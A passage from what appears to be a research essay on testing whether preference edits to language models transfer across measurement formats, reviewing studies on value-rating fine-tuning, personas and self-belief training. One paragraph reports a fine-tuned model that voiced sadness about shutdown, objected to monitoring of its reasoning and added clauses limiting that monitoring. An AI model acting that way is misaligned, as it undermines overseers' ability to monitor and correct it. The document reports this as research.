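Repeating each method more times hardly affects agreement about levels, because it doesn't reduce the stable differences between methods. It improves agreement about shifts a lot, because noise is the only source of disagreement about shifts in this example.

The example favours the edit because it assumes that none of the change is format-bound. It also assumes that the two methods respond to the same preference. If forced choices and ramps correlate near zero because they measure different dispositions, a successful edit to one disposition may leave the other unchanged, and subtraction will not help. When baseline agreement is low, a held-out method's failure to shift is therefore weaker evidence that the edit is format-bound. A clear shift in a method that agreed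 poorly with the trained one before the edit is more informative, provided the preferences the edit did not target stay the same.

Some evidence suggests that methods can respond together to a deliberate change. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety optimised text, images and other inputs so that models would prefer them in forced choices. These inputs also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness and made their replies more positive, although the optimisation used neither measure. The researchers take this as a sign of a shared underlying property.

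That result is useful, but at least some of it has a simpler explanation. The example of optimised text on their website describes warm sunlight, children's laughter and being loved, and contains the word "happy". Text like that could make almost any later answer more cheerful. The same explanation may apply to the optimised images, which look like noise to people but which models described as kittens, hearts and smiling faces. These inputs also give the model something pleasant, whereas a preference edit is meant to change what the model favours when the options stay the same.

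The persona results have a similar weakness. All three methods agreed about differences that the researchers had created, which is encouraging for detecting edits. But the same description of the model's character was in the prompt whenever it answered. Fine-tuning adds no such description, so it can affect each method's results only through the weights.

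## Choosing methods that share little with the training format

Two methods can agree because they measure the same preference or because they share the same errors. In Hung's forced-choice task, the models' choices correlated .99 with their predictions of those choices, but the two tasks are so similar that their results would probably agree whatever they measured. To test an edit, a researcher needs methods that are unlikely to share errors.

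Two methods are more independent when they share fewer sources of error. Campbell and Fiske treated independence as a matter of degree. Ideally, a researcher would have no reason to expect shared method variance. Where the trait makes that impossible, they advised varying the situation, the people who supply the observations and the scoring. Independent methods can still correlate highly. A mercury thermometer and an infrared sensor share few sources of error, but they give similar readings of a room's temperature because both measure it well.

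Subtracting the control checkpoint's score cancels any error that the training leaves unchanged. Errors matter when the training could change them in both methods at once. The researcher therefore has to consider what habits the training might have taught, and on which other methods those habits would also affect scores.

### How a shared method inflates agreement

Suppose a researcher scores many checkpoints on one preference by two methods, and standardises the scores so that each has a variance of 1. Each score depends partly on the preference, $T$, and partly on a method factor, $M$, such as how decisively the checkpoint answers:

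$$Y_1=.5\,T+.7\,M+E_1,\qquad Y_2=.5\,T+.7\,M+E_2$$

If the preference, the method factor and the two errors are unrelated, the correlation between the methods is

$$r=(.5\times .5)+(.7\times .7)=.25+.49=.74.$$

A correlation of .74 looks like strong convergent validity, but only .25 of it comes from the preference. Lance (2024), in *A primer on method effects on observed correlations with examples*, uses the same kind of factor model to explain how traits, methods and measurement error combine in a correlation. Changing what the two scores have in common gives four results:

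| What the two scores share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The preference and the method factor | .74 |
| The method factor only | .49 |
| The preference only | .25 |
| Neither | .00 |

A researcher who measured only one preference would see only the .74. If they also measured an unrelated preference, they would find the .49 and could subtract it from the .74 to get the .25.

The loading of .7 is high, since it means the method accounts for 49% of the variance in each score. *Method Effects, Measurement Error, and Substantive Conclusions* (2010) reviews multitrait-multimethod studies of organisations and puts the average at 18%. With that figure and the same trait loading, the correlation would be .43, and .18 of it would still come from the method. *Method Variance in Organizational Research* calls it an urban legend that using the same method automatically inflates correlations, and recommends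 looking for the specific biases that arise when a particular method is used to measure a particular construct. *A New Perspective on Method Variance* (Spector, Rosen and colleagues, 2019) also favours examining each measure separately. That seems right for language models too, because labels such as "rating" and "choice" give too little information about which errors two methods share.

Campbell and Fiske's reanalysis of a 1952 study by J. B. Carroll shows the inflation in real data. People completed a personality inventory and rated themselves on the same five traits, and their peers rated them too. The inventory and the self-ratings both depend on how people see themselves. These are the average correlations:

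| Pair of methods | Same trait | Different traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and self-ratings | .52 | .27 | .25 |
| Inventory and peer ratings | .33 | .14 | .19 |
| Self-ratings and peer ratings | .39 | .16 | .23 |

Subtracting the correlations between different traits removes most of the first pair's large apparent advantage in convergent validity, because those correlations are also higher for that pair. Subtracting shifts in untouched preferences works the same way, provided the shared error affects every preference about equally.

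### What two methods can share

The most direct overlap is in the answer tokens, the pieces of text that the researcher uses to measure the preference. Training on A-or-B questions changes how likely the model is to write "A" or "B", and any method that relies on those letters could pick up the change. A rating scale labelled A to E therefore shares more with the training than one labelled 1 to 5. Replacing the letters with "Red" and "Blue" removes this overlap but leaves the rest of the question unchanged.

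Two methods may also share the format of asking the model to compare listed options. A model could learn to pick the option that sounds more useful or has the longer description, without changing how it treats each task when it sees that task alone. This habit could affect A-or-B questions, rankings, and most choices that require the model to give something up.

Shared item wording can link methods that otherwise look quite different. If every method describes the task as "convert ten temperatures to Celsius", an edit that changed the model's reaction to that phrase would shift the results of all of them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports a related problem in tests of social bias, where models' rankings on one benchmark's gender and race tests were more alike than their rankings on different benchmarks' gender tests. The design of the test apparently mattered more than the kind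 of bias. A researcher can avoid a shared task description by giving the model the work itself, such as a file of temperatures.

Most of the verbal methods also rely on the model's descriptions of its own preferences. An edit could teach a model to say it likes orderly work without changing which work it does. With a choice that involves a trade-off, the researcher doesn't have to ask for an opinion and can instead offer the model two jobs and see which one it starts.

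The conversational setting matters because a model may answer questionnaires one way and behave differently during a task. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) followed eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters through 100 conversations each. They tracked four states with probes, which are directions in a model's activations that separate states such as happy and sad. Then they asked the models to rate the same states from 0 to 9.

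Asking for a rating moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far. The ratings were related to the probe scores after the rating question, but only weakly to those before it. Two questionnaire methods could therefore give matching results about a state that the questions helped create.

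When responses are free text, the grader is part of the method. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compares how 53 models rank on reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, and estimates what makes two benchmarks produce similar rankings. Sharing a score format had a larger effect (.275) than sharing a concept (.138). When the analysis distinguished only between AI judges and all other scoring, the effect of format rose to .526 and the effect of concept disappeared. The .526 figure may exaggerate the judges' influence because they scored the free-response refusal benchmarks, so format and subject partly overlapped. Even so, a researcher who uses one model to grade several kinds of text shouldn't count them as fully separate methods.

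A grader can also make different preferences look alike. In another study that Campbell and Fiske examined, observers rated how popular people were and how much they seemed to like others. The ratings correlated .84 and .73 when the same observers rated both traits in one task, but .47 and .32 when the two measures came from separate tasks. A model that grades free text should probably score each preference in a separate conversation, so that its judgement of one can't influence the next.

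Different graders don't guarantee useful results, though. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares the psychological trait scores that two programs, SEANCE and LangExtract, produced from text. Their scores for the same trait correlated only .06 on average (range .01 to .12). The paper attributes this to differences in absolute values, but those don't affect a correlation. At least one program must have been measuring mostly noise or something other than the trait. If a researcher used the two programs as separate methods, their disagreement about an edit would be very weak evidence about the model.

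Methods that share features risk sharing errors, but they don't necessarily do so. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras gave models two kinds of self-report question about the same 12 tendencies, such as hedging and creativity. The models rated statements about their typical behaviour (direct items) and chose the response they would be most likely to give in a scenario (scenario items). They answered both kinds with a single number, and the prompts were similar, yet the models' rankings on the two kinds were unrelated (mean correlation of −.067).

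### How much each method overlaps with the training

The same method can be a strict test of one edit and an easy test of another. The grades below show how strict each method is for an edit trained on A-or-B questions and for one trained on numeric ratings. They are judgements based on the features each method shares with the training format, not measurements.

| Method | Overlap with pairwise training | Overlap with rating training |
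|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice on new tasks | Nearly complete. Only the tasks differ. | Medium. Both ask about the model's likes in a questionnaire and want a very short answer. |
| Rating of new tasks | Medium, for the same reasons. | Nearly complete. Only the tasks differ. |
| Ranking | High. Both ask the model to compare listed options and say which it prefers. | Medium. The model could rank tasks by rating each one in turn. |
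| Free text | Low. Both ask what the model would like. | Low, for the same reason. |
| Costly choice answered with a letter | High. The answer tokens and the list of options are the same. | Medium. The answer is short, and the prices may be numbers. |
| Costly choice made by acting | Low. The model still has two options. | Low, if the price is not a number. |

Ranking shares less with training on ratings than with training on pairwise comparisons. A habit learned from comparing two options applies easily to ranking six, while a habit of giving high numbers may not affect an ordered list. Costly-choice tests also need care after training on ratings, because a model trained to answer 1 out of 6 for an unwanted value, as in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, might treat small numbers differently in other prompts, including the points in a game. The researcher could require extra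 work instead of points.

Free text and acting are the most useful pair because they also share little with each other. The free-text question lists no options, and in the acting task the model can choose a job without describing itself. If both measures shift in the intended direction, a single answering habit is unlikely to be the reason. The pair loses some of this advantage if the researcher uses the same model to grade the text and to judge which job was done, or describes the work in the same words in both tasks.

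How much a test method shares with the training format has to be judged separately for each edit. DPO often trains on pairs of free-text answers, so free text is then the trained method. The model that judged those pairs should not also grade the test. A probe fitted to a model's pairwise choices shares some of its method with pairwise choice, even though the model gives no answer when a researcher reads the probe.

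The grades can be wrong, because fine-tuning can spread habits beyond the training format, as it did with the terse answers in *InstructReplay*. If an edit shortened everything the model wrote, even free text would share an error with the training format. A researcher can check for some of these effects by comparing the edited model's outputs with the control checkpoint's on length, style and refusals.

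### Two questionnaires as two methods

Two seemingly different methods can easily amount to one, as an early study of personality in language models shows. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two established questionnaires about the same five traits, one with 300 items and the other with 44. They took the agreement between the two as evidence of convergent validity.

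Correlations can't be calculated without variation, so the researchers gave each model 1,250 versions of the prompt, combining 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the response scale. A biography might mention a favourite food or a job in an animal shelter, and the model had to answer as someone who fitted it. The researchers then calculated which point on the scale the model was most likely to give.

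The average correlation between the questionnaires reached .90 for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o but was close to zero for base models. This is useful evidence that models trained to follow instructions answer personality items coherently. But both questionnaires asked for self-ratings on a five-point scale, and the researchers used the same prompt versions and scoring for both. A biography that made the model answer like a cheerful person would raise related scores on both questionnaires, and a way of presenting the scale that drew higher ratings could do the same.

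The researchers tested discriminant validity. For Flan-PaLM 540B, correlations for the same trait exceeded those for different traits by .51 on average, so the method alone can't explain the convergent correlation of .90. But supposedly different traits still had an average correlation of about .39, ignoring sign. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a convergent correlation of .84 but a difference of only .28, so its average for different traits was about .56. The two questionnaires had different items and were based on different theories, but in the terms used here they were closer to two forms of one method.

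Serapio-García and colleagues also tested social media posts written by some models, a method that shares much less with a rating scale. They report that changing a model's personality through the prompt affected the posts as well as the questionnaire scores. Posts are a better test than a second questionnaire of whether a change extends beyond self-ratings.

### Do self-reports and AI judges make the same mistakes?

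Free text graded by another model may still overlap with self-report, because the grader has also learned from human writing and from training to be a good assistant. Its scores might reflect some of the same assumptions about helpful behaviour as the subject's answers. Contreras's study, published in June 2026, tested whether self-reports and AI judges' ratings share variance that human ratings lack.

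The 25 models came from 17 developers. Contreras wrote 300 self-report items about behaviours such as hedging and refusing harmless requests, and gave each model every item 30 times. Factor analysis of the 240 direct items produced five traits, measured by the 100 items that fitted them best. Contreras then measured behaviour by having each model answer 20 ordinary user prompts five times, for 2,500 samples in all.

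Each of three models judged every sample except those from its own developer's models, and 151 people rated 300 of the samples. Each correlation below is calculated across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
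| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 |

Responsiveness covers how much a model adapts to the user, structures its answers and engages with the request. On this trait, self-reports agreed much more with the AI judges' ratings than with people's (p = .042), although the judges and the people rated the same kind of behaviour. A researcher using only AI judges might have concluded that the self-reports were valid.

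A single underlying trait could still produce unequal correlations if some methods measured it better than others. Suppose its loadings on self-report, human ratings and judges' ratings are $a$, $h$ and $j$, all between 0 and 1. Then

$$r_{\text{self, human}}=ah\;\geq\;(aj)(hj)=r_{\text{self, judge}}\times r_{\text{human, judge}}.$$

The observed correlation on the left is .18, and the right-hand side is about .32. The difference of −.14 has a 95% confidence interval from −.36 to .07, so Contreras could not rule out a single trait, although the difference suggests that self-reports and judges share something else.

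The other traits weaken the case further, because self-reports of boldness and verbosity were closer to the human ratings than to the judges'. Five independent tests with no real effects would have about a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below .05. Responsiveness might still be special, since it is close to what developers train assistants to be. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't remove the link between self-reports and judges' ratings, so any error they share on this trait is probably subtler than a preference for long answers.

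The judges' bias is easier to see on verbosity, where their ratings correlated .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings. Verbosity here meant unrequested elaboration, not length. If an edit made a model's answers longer, these judges' ratings could show a change in verbosity that people would hardly notice. Contreras also points out that agreement among several AI judges wouldn't expose a bias they all share. Human raters therefore need to score at least some of the free text in a test of an edit.

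### What happens when tests match the teaching

Education researchers have long faced the same problem with programmes that teach children the material on the researchers' own test. In *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, Slavin and Madden (2011) distinguished tests of content that only the experimental group had learned from tests of content that both groups had learned. Using studies from three reviews by the What Works Clearinghouse, an American government service that rates teaching programmes, they compared the average effects on the two kinds of test, measured in standard deviations.

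| Subject | Tests matched to the programme | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 studies | +0.45 | −0.03 |
| Reading, 10 studies | +0.51 | +0.06 |

Some studies had only one kind of test, but the pattern was nearly identical in those that had both. The averages were +0.43 and −0.03 in the five mathematics studies with both kinds, and +0.52 and +0.06 in the five reading studies.

*Daisy Quest* is a computer program that teaches children to recognise the sounds in words. In one study, children who used it did far better on tests of this skill than children who had used drawing and mathematics software (+0.85). On the same tests, they did worse than children whose teacher had covered the same material without a computer (−0.46). Whether a test favours the treatment therefore depends on what the control group has learned. This is another reason to give the control checkpoint the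 same prompts and the same kind of answers as the edited model.

One of Slavin and Madden's rules applies directly to preference edits. If a programme gives students extensive practice with an unusual response format and the control group gets none, they count any test in that format as part of the treatment. Their figures don't show how much practice with a format adds on its own, because most of the matched tests also covered content the control group had never studied. The sample was also small, and they had a position to defend, since their review series already excluded matched tests.

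Later research supports the general pattern but suggests a smaller effect. *How Methodological Features Affect Effect Sizes in Education* examines 645 studies and reports effects roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, analysed answers to individual items, using 54 effect sizes from 32 randomised trials. Effects were 0.14 standard deviations larger on researchers' own tests than on independent tests. Effects also tended to be larger on tests where the treatment affected some items much more than others, but adjusting for this unevenness only reduced the gap to 0.12, so most of it remains unexplained.

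A gain on a matched test can be real without showing a broader improvement. Children who practise an unusual kind of geometry do learn some geometry, but a test of that geometry can't show that they have become better at mathematics in general. Similarly, a shift in A-or-B answers after an edit can't show that the model's preferences have changed beyond that format.

### Selecting the methods

A researcher can begin by listing each candidate method's answer tokens, options, wording, setting and grader, and whether it asks the model to describe itself. It is better to compare this list with the training data than with the name of the training method. For example, a data set labeled pairwise may also contain explanations of each choice, and a free-text method would then resemble the training format.

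The researcher next tests whether each method can detect a change in preference. This requires a planted change, one whose direction is known in advance, in a separate copy of the model. A system prompt is the easiest way to make one. Serapio-García and colleagues used trait adjectives and qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to set a trait at nine levels. In 11 of the 12 models they tested, the questionnaire scores followed the requested level closely, with average rank correlations of at least .80. Using several levels instead of two shows whether a method responds in proportion to the instructions or only to extreme ones.

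Activation steering can also provide a planted change, but researchers should check more than whether a measure moves in the expected direction, because a method can respond to the change and still be poor at telling one state from another. In Martorell and Bianchi's experiments, steering a model along the probe for a state changed its rating of that state as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. An AI judge also detected the intended difference in the model's ordinary replies more often than chance in all 32. Without steering, however, a rating was most strongly related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations, when chance would give about eight with four probes to choose from.

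The planted change should involve a different preference from the target, so that the researcher doesn't adjust the final test to suit the edit. It should also be about as large as the change the edit is likely to produce, because a method could detect the effect of a blunt instruction to love arithmetic but miss a subtler change.

A planted format-only change tests for the opposite failure. The researcher could train a copy of the model to pick whichever option has the longer description in A-or-B questions, then write the test items so that converting temperatures always has the longer description. The copy will seem to prefer converting temperatures in pairwise choices. If it also starts to rank or rate tasks with longer descriptions more highly, the habit affects those methods too. Published examples of this control are hard to find, although it needs only one more short training run.

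Hypothetical results from both planted changes might look like this, measured as shifts in standard deviations:

| Method | Planted preference | Planted habit |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ranking | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Rating | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Free text | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Costly choice made by acting | 0.5 | 0.0 |

A shift of 0.6 in ranking would be hard to interpret here, because either a change in preference or a habit could produce it. The same shift in free text would be much better evidence of a changed preference. If the two effects add together, the researcher can also estimate how much of each an edit produced. Suppose an edit shifts pairwise choice by 1.2 and costly choice by 0.4. The shift in costly choice implies a preference change 0.8 times the size of the planted one. That change accounts for 0.8 of the pairwise shift, and the habit accounts for the other 0.4. The predicted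 shifts are then 0.88 for ranking, 0.64 for rating and 0.48 for free text, which the researcher can compare with the actual results.

This calculation only covers habits like the planted one. A model might instead learn to guess what the public would choose, which could affect any question that asks for an opinion, including free-text questions. A sensible design would plant at least two habits, one tied to the layout of the question and one to the role the model thinks it is playing. Any method that responds to a habit as strongly as to a preference should be grouped with the trained method, and any method that responds to neither should be dropped.

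The researcher should then fix the whole battery before making the edit, including the items, the graders and the shift that would count as success. If four held-out methods are insensitive and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one shows a significant shift at the 5% level is about 19%. A researcher who chose the best method afterwards could therefore find support for a format-bound edit fairly often. The items should be fixed for a similar reason. Gilbert and Soland describe an argument that researchers who run a programme tend to select the items most sensitive to it, intentionally or not.

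Researchers should hold out at least one method that shares little with the training format, using it for neither training nor model selection. A task where the model has to act, and give something up, to get what it prefers is a good candidate after either kind of training, provided the task detected the planted preference. If researchers look at the result, change the edit and test again, they need a different held-out method for the new version.

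## Experiments that edit in one format and test in another

*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* is the closest published match to this design. Nie, Mai and colleagues trained models on ratings, then tested for the change in moral judgements and text games. That goes further than utility control, whose main test used the same A-or-B format as its training. Other researchers have made changes through self-descriptions, choices or a model's activations, and their results differ on how easily a change made in one format carries over to another.

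### Training on value ratings

Nie and colleagues used 594 short statements expressing the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory, such as one about being eager to set high standards. They first recorded how a model rated each statement from 1 to 6. To weaken a value, they changed the ratings of its statements to 1, kept the other ratings, and fine-tuned the model on the result. Doing this for each of the ten values in three models produced 30 edited checkpoints, which they compared with control checkpoints.

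Ratings of new statements about the target value fell by an average of 2.26 points in Falcon3 7B, 2.39 in LLaMA3.1 8B and 2.57 in Qwen3 8B. Ratings of the other values moved by an average of 0.31, 0.56 and 0.18. These last three figures average absolute changes, so some of the movement is probably noise. Hedonism was an exception, as its ratings fell by only 0.00, 0.58 and 0.30 when it was the target.

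The tests so far apply the old method to new items. For a new method, the researchers took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value at stake and the verdicts that people who care a lot or a little about that value would give. In one example, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a friend a large sum. Someone who values security highly would probably side with the writer, and someone who cares little about it would probably side with the friend. Two people checked 290 of the labels and gave average scores out of 5 of 4.10 for the value and 4.38 for the verdicts.

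The edited model should move towards the verdict of someone who cares little about the target value. The score for this, called probability gain, is

$$\Delta p_{\text{low}}-\Delta p_{\text{high}}+0.5\,\Delta p_{\text{third}},$$

where each $\Delta p$ is the change in the probability of a verdict relative to the control checkpoint. "Low" and "high" are the verdicts expected from someone who cares little or a lot, and "third" is the remaining one. The average gains were 5.1, 10.6 and 18.5 percentage points. They look larger than they are, because probability that moves from one expected verdict to the opposite one counts twice. Moving about 9 points of probability in this way would produce the gain of 18.5.

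The table below shows the shifts for the seven values with enough posts to analyse. Each cell lists the results for Falcon, LLaMA and Qwen in that order, and a positive number is a shift in the intended direction.

| Value | Ratings (trained method) | Moral judgements | Text-game score | Pairwise choice, ranking, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1.8, 2.4, 3.0 | 12.5, 25.6, 8.7 | Missing | Missing |
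| Achievement | 3.0, 3.3, 2.6 | 13.7, 19.2, 39.6 | 9.6, 3.1, 7.3 | Missing |
| Power | 1.5, 1.6, 1.9 | −0.9, 7.4, 5.4 | 5.2, 2.2, −6.6 | Missing |
| Security | 2.8, 3.1, 3.0 | 10.6, 12.4, 60.7 | Missing | Missing |
| Conformity | 2.3, 1.9, 3.1 | −3.6, −2.4, −3.0 | Missing | Missing |
| Benevolence | 2.6, 3.6, 3.5 | 3.5, 9.0, 14.0 | Missing | Missing |
| Universalism | 3.2, 2.7, 3.3 | 3.6, 8.2, 14.6 | Missing | Missing |
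| Untouched values | 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 (either direction) | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Five of the seven values transferred to moral judgements in all three models. This is fairly good evidence that the edits did more than teach the models to write "1", because here the models give verdicts in words on somebody else's conduct and don't have to describe themselves.

The size of the transfer is harder to interpret. Qwen's high average depends on Security, and without it the average would be 9.5, slightly below LLaMA's 10.2. Values whose ratings fell more did not reliably show larger changes in judgement. Across the seven values, the two columns correlate .30 in Falcon, .36 in LLaMA and .01 in Qwen, though seven values are too few to estimate a correlation well.

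The most important gap, in the bottom row, is that Nie and colleagues tested each checkpoint only on posts about its own target value. An edit that made a model harsher towards everyone would score a gain wherever the expected verdict was mostly "in the wrong", whether or not it weakened the model's preference for the value. For Security in Qwen, at least 30 points of probability must have moved, and it would be useful to know whether that checkpoint's verdicts on posts about kindness or ambition also changed. Testing this would only require running the existing checkpoints on the existing posts.

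The researchers also tried the opposite edit, training models to rate a value 6. This shifted moral judgements much less (by averages of 0.6, 3.6 and 2.1 points in the intended direction). They suggest this is because the ratings were already high, leaving little room to raise them.

Fine-tuning on ratings did better than DPO and activation steering built from the same statements. DPO's average gains were 1.1, −3.6 and 0.3, and the best result for steering was 1.2. Without ratings from the models edited by DPO and steering, it is impossible to tell whether those edits worked only in the format used for editing or had no effect at all.

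### Why Conformity did not transfer

Conformity looks like a textbook format-bound change. Its ratings fell by about two to three points, while the moral judgements moved slightly the wrong way. (If the third verdict earns no credit, Falcon's result becomes a small positive gain of 1.7, but the other two remain below zero.)

Nie and colleagues suspected the wording of the training statements. About three-quarters of the Conformity statements contained words for restraint or rule-following, such as "adhere" and "obey", and only a fifth contained words for action, such as "choose" and "pursue". For openness to change, the group of values that includes Self-direction, the proportions were 16.5% and 53.7%. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the Conformity statements as things a person actively does, and trained the models again. They also did the reverse for three values that had transferred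 well. The gains in moral judgement changed as follows for three of the four values:

| Value | Rewording | Falcon3 7B | LLaMA3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Restraint to action | −3.6 to 3.6 | −2.4 to 2.8 | −3.0 to 2.0 |
| Benevolence | Action to restraint | 3.5 to −0.6 | 9.0 to 1.3 | 14.0 to 10.4 |
| Universalism | Action to restraint | 3.6 to −0.2 | 8.2 to 2.2 | 14.6 to −11.8 |

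Self-direction, the fourth value, also transferred less in all three models after rewording. The pattern is consistent enough to take seriously, although the gains that rewording restored to Conformity are small. A researcher using only the original statements might have concluded that this kind of training can't change how a model applies Conformity.

The effect of wording has at least two possible explanations. Statements about actions may give the model a clearer idea of what caring about a value involves, or they may just resemble the test, since every Reddit post is about something a person did. If the second explanation is right, the rewording increased the overlap between training and test, and the extra transfer is weaker evidence of a changed value.

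Rewriting can also alter the content. One Self-direction statement originally said that setting one's own goals in education motivates one to excel. The rewritten version says that clear personal goals are important for staying motivated. It is less active, but it also puts less emphasis on deciding for oneself, which is what Self-direction means.

### Numbers in the text games

The second new method was MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which the model picks actions, earns points and can break moral rules. Nie and colleagues used it to test only the edits that weakened Achievement and Power.

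Weakening Achievement lowered the game score in all three models, as one would expect of a player who cares less about success. It also reduced the total of recorded moral violations by 5.0 in Qwen, 1.4 in Falcon and 0.5 in LLaMA. Weakening Power raised the game score in Qwen and lowered it in the other two models. The games' measure of power rose in LLaMA, fell slightly in Falcon and did not change in Qwen. The researchers reasonably point out that their Power statements were about legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, while the games record power-seeking, so the games and the ratings may not have measured the same thing.

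The Achievement result may have a simpler explanation. The edit taught the model to answer "1" when a statement was about achievement. In the games, the model also had to reply with a whole number, the prompt listed "target achievements", and "1" selected the second action on the list. A model that had learned to write "1" near the word "achievement" would often take the second action, whatever it was, and would probably play badly. Shuffling the actions, or counting how often each checkpoint answered "1", would show whether this happened.

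Falcon's results add to the doubt, because its raw points fell almost as much after the Power edit (24.5) as after the Achievement edit (29.1). Most of the fall may therefore have little to do with achievement. The games are a valuable test of a whole series of decisions, but as a held-out method they share more with the ratings than they first appear to.

### Personas that change the questionnaire

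A system prompt is the easiest way to edit a preference, but it may change little beyond what the model says. In *Mind the Gap*, giving models a list of their own stated values did not reliably make their choices match those values. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for personality in *The Personality Illusion*.

They gave 12 models two separate personas built from trait words, one agreeable and one self-regulated. With each persona, the models filled in personality questionnaires and did one behavioural task. For agreeableness, the model answered a moral dilemma twice, the second time after a user had disagreed with it. Changing its answer to match the user's counted as sycophancy. For self-regulation, the task was the Columbia Card Task, in which the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some bring a loss.

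Han and colleagues then tested how well each measure predicted whether a model had been given the persona. A one-standard-deviation increase in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds of the agreeable persona by about 37 to 81, depending on how they wrote the prompt. For sycophancy, the factor was between 0.95 and 1.4. For the self-regulated persona, the factors were about 9 to 18 for self-reports and 0.9 to 1.2 for risk-taking.

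This contrast doesn't show that the personas had no effect on behaviour in general. The researchers chose these two tasks because they had shown the most counterintuitive patterns in the unedited models. The expected links also come from studies of people, and a model playing an agreeable character could be warm to a user without changing its view of a moral dilemma. Nobody had first shown that the tasks could detect the intended kind of change.

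Sycophancy may have been an especially poor choice, because a persona can hardly strengthen a disposition that isn't already stable. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that sycophancy depends heavily on what else is in the conversation. For several models, sycophantic behaviour in one session was almost the reverse of that in another, with a correlation of −.96 for Qwen 235B.

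The self-reports weren't specific to the trait either. The self-regulated persona had a larger effect on reported conscientiousness than on reported self-regulation, and it lowered reported agreeableness and openness. A developer who wanted to change only one trait would have had to measure the others to notice these side effects.

### When training on words changes more than words

Fine-tuning a model on self-descriptions can have wider effects than a persona prompt. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The reactions in each training set expressed one of six beliefs about oneself, such as that one is incapable or lovable, but rarely named the belief.

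The test was a questionnaire with 96 situations, written with clinicians. For each situation, the model chose among six replies, one for each belief. Some parts of the questionnaire were unlike the training material, such as those on how a person copes, what they remember and how they explain events. In those parts, the share of answers expressing the trained belief rose from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%.

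Wu and colleagues tested discriminant validity. Training on neutral replies to the same events did not produce the shift. The models also did not just become gloomier or more cheerful, since the trained belief accounted for 46% to 52% of the answers that shared its tone, when an even split would give 33%. The beliefs were not perfectly separated, because training on "unlovable" raised "worthless" more than "unlovable". The clinicians who checked the questionnaire had also confused these two most often, so they may be hard to separate by any method.

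The training also changed behaviour on unrelated tasks. On factual questions that the models had answered correctly, models trained to react as though incapable said "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as those trained on the opposite belief. The comparison doesn't show whether the first group became more hesitant or the second more confident. But the researchers had predicted the difference, and it appeared in a method that has almost nothing in common with reactions to a late bus.

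One of their checks may help explain why *The Personality Illusion* got such different results. When they described a belief in the prompt instead of training it, the model's answers also moved towards that belief, but controlling for how similar each answer was to the description reduced the effect from 0.28 to 0.02. With training, a clear effect remained after the same control. A persona prompt may therefore work largely by making answers that sound like the prompt more likely, which would change questionnaire answers but have little effect on how the model plays a card game.

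A model's beliefs about itself are distinct from its preferences, but the two can be connected. The post *Consciousness Cluster* reports that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 600 examples of claiming to be conscious also changed its preferences. The model expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to the monitoring of its reasoning and asked for more autonomy, none of which was in the training data. Its views on having a body or undergoing adversarial testing did not clearly change, so the fine-tuning hadn't simply made it agree with every statement about machine rights.

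When a simulated user invited the model to contribute to a proposal on monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added clauses to limit the monitoring. But it acted on its new preferences only when the researchers explicitly prompted it to, and it kept helping with tasks that it said conflicted with them. The tests therefore found no sign that the model would give up helpfulness for its new stated preferences, though the researchers say that they did not test behaviour extensively.

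### Models that describe the choices they learned

If training on descriptions sometimes changes behaviour, the reverse should sometimes happen too. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) summarises the best-known example, an experiment in *Tell me about yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025). Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse decisions, then asked the models to describe themselves. The training examples never named the tendency and the later conversation gave no hint of it, but the models still described it with significant accuracy. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition in choosing between lotteries.

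A broad tendency like this has only two or three possible descriptions, so a model could get it right for crude reasons. Plunkett and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini much more detailed preferences. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and the character chose the option $o$ with the higher value of

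$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i.$$

Here $o_i$ is the option's score on attribute $i$, and $\omega_i$ is the weight this character gives that attribute. The weights were drawn at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data contained 50 choices for each character but not the weights.

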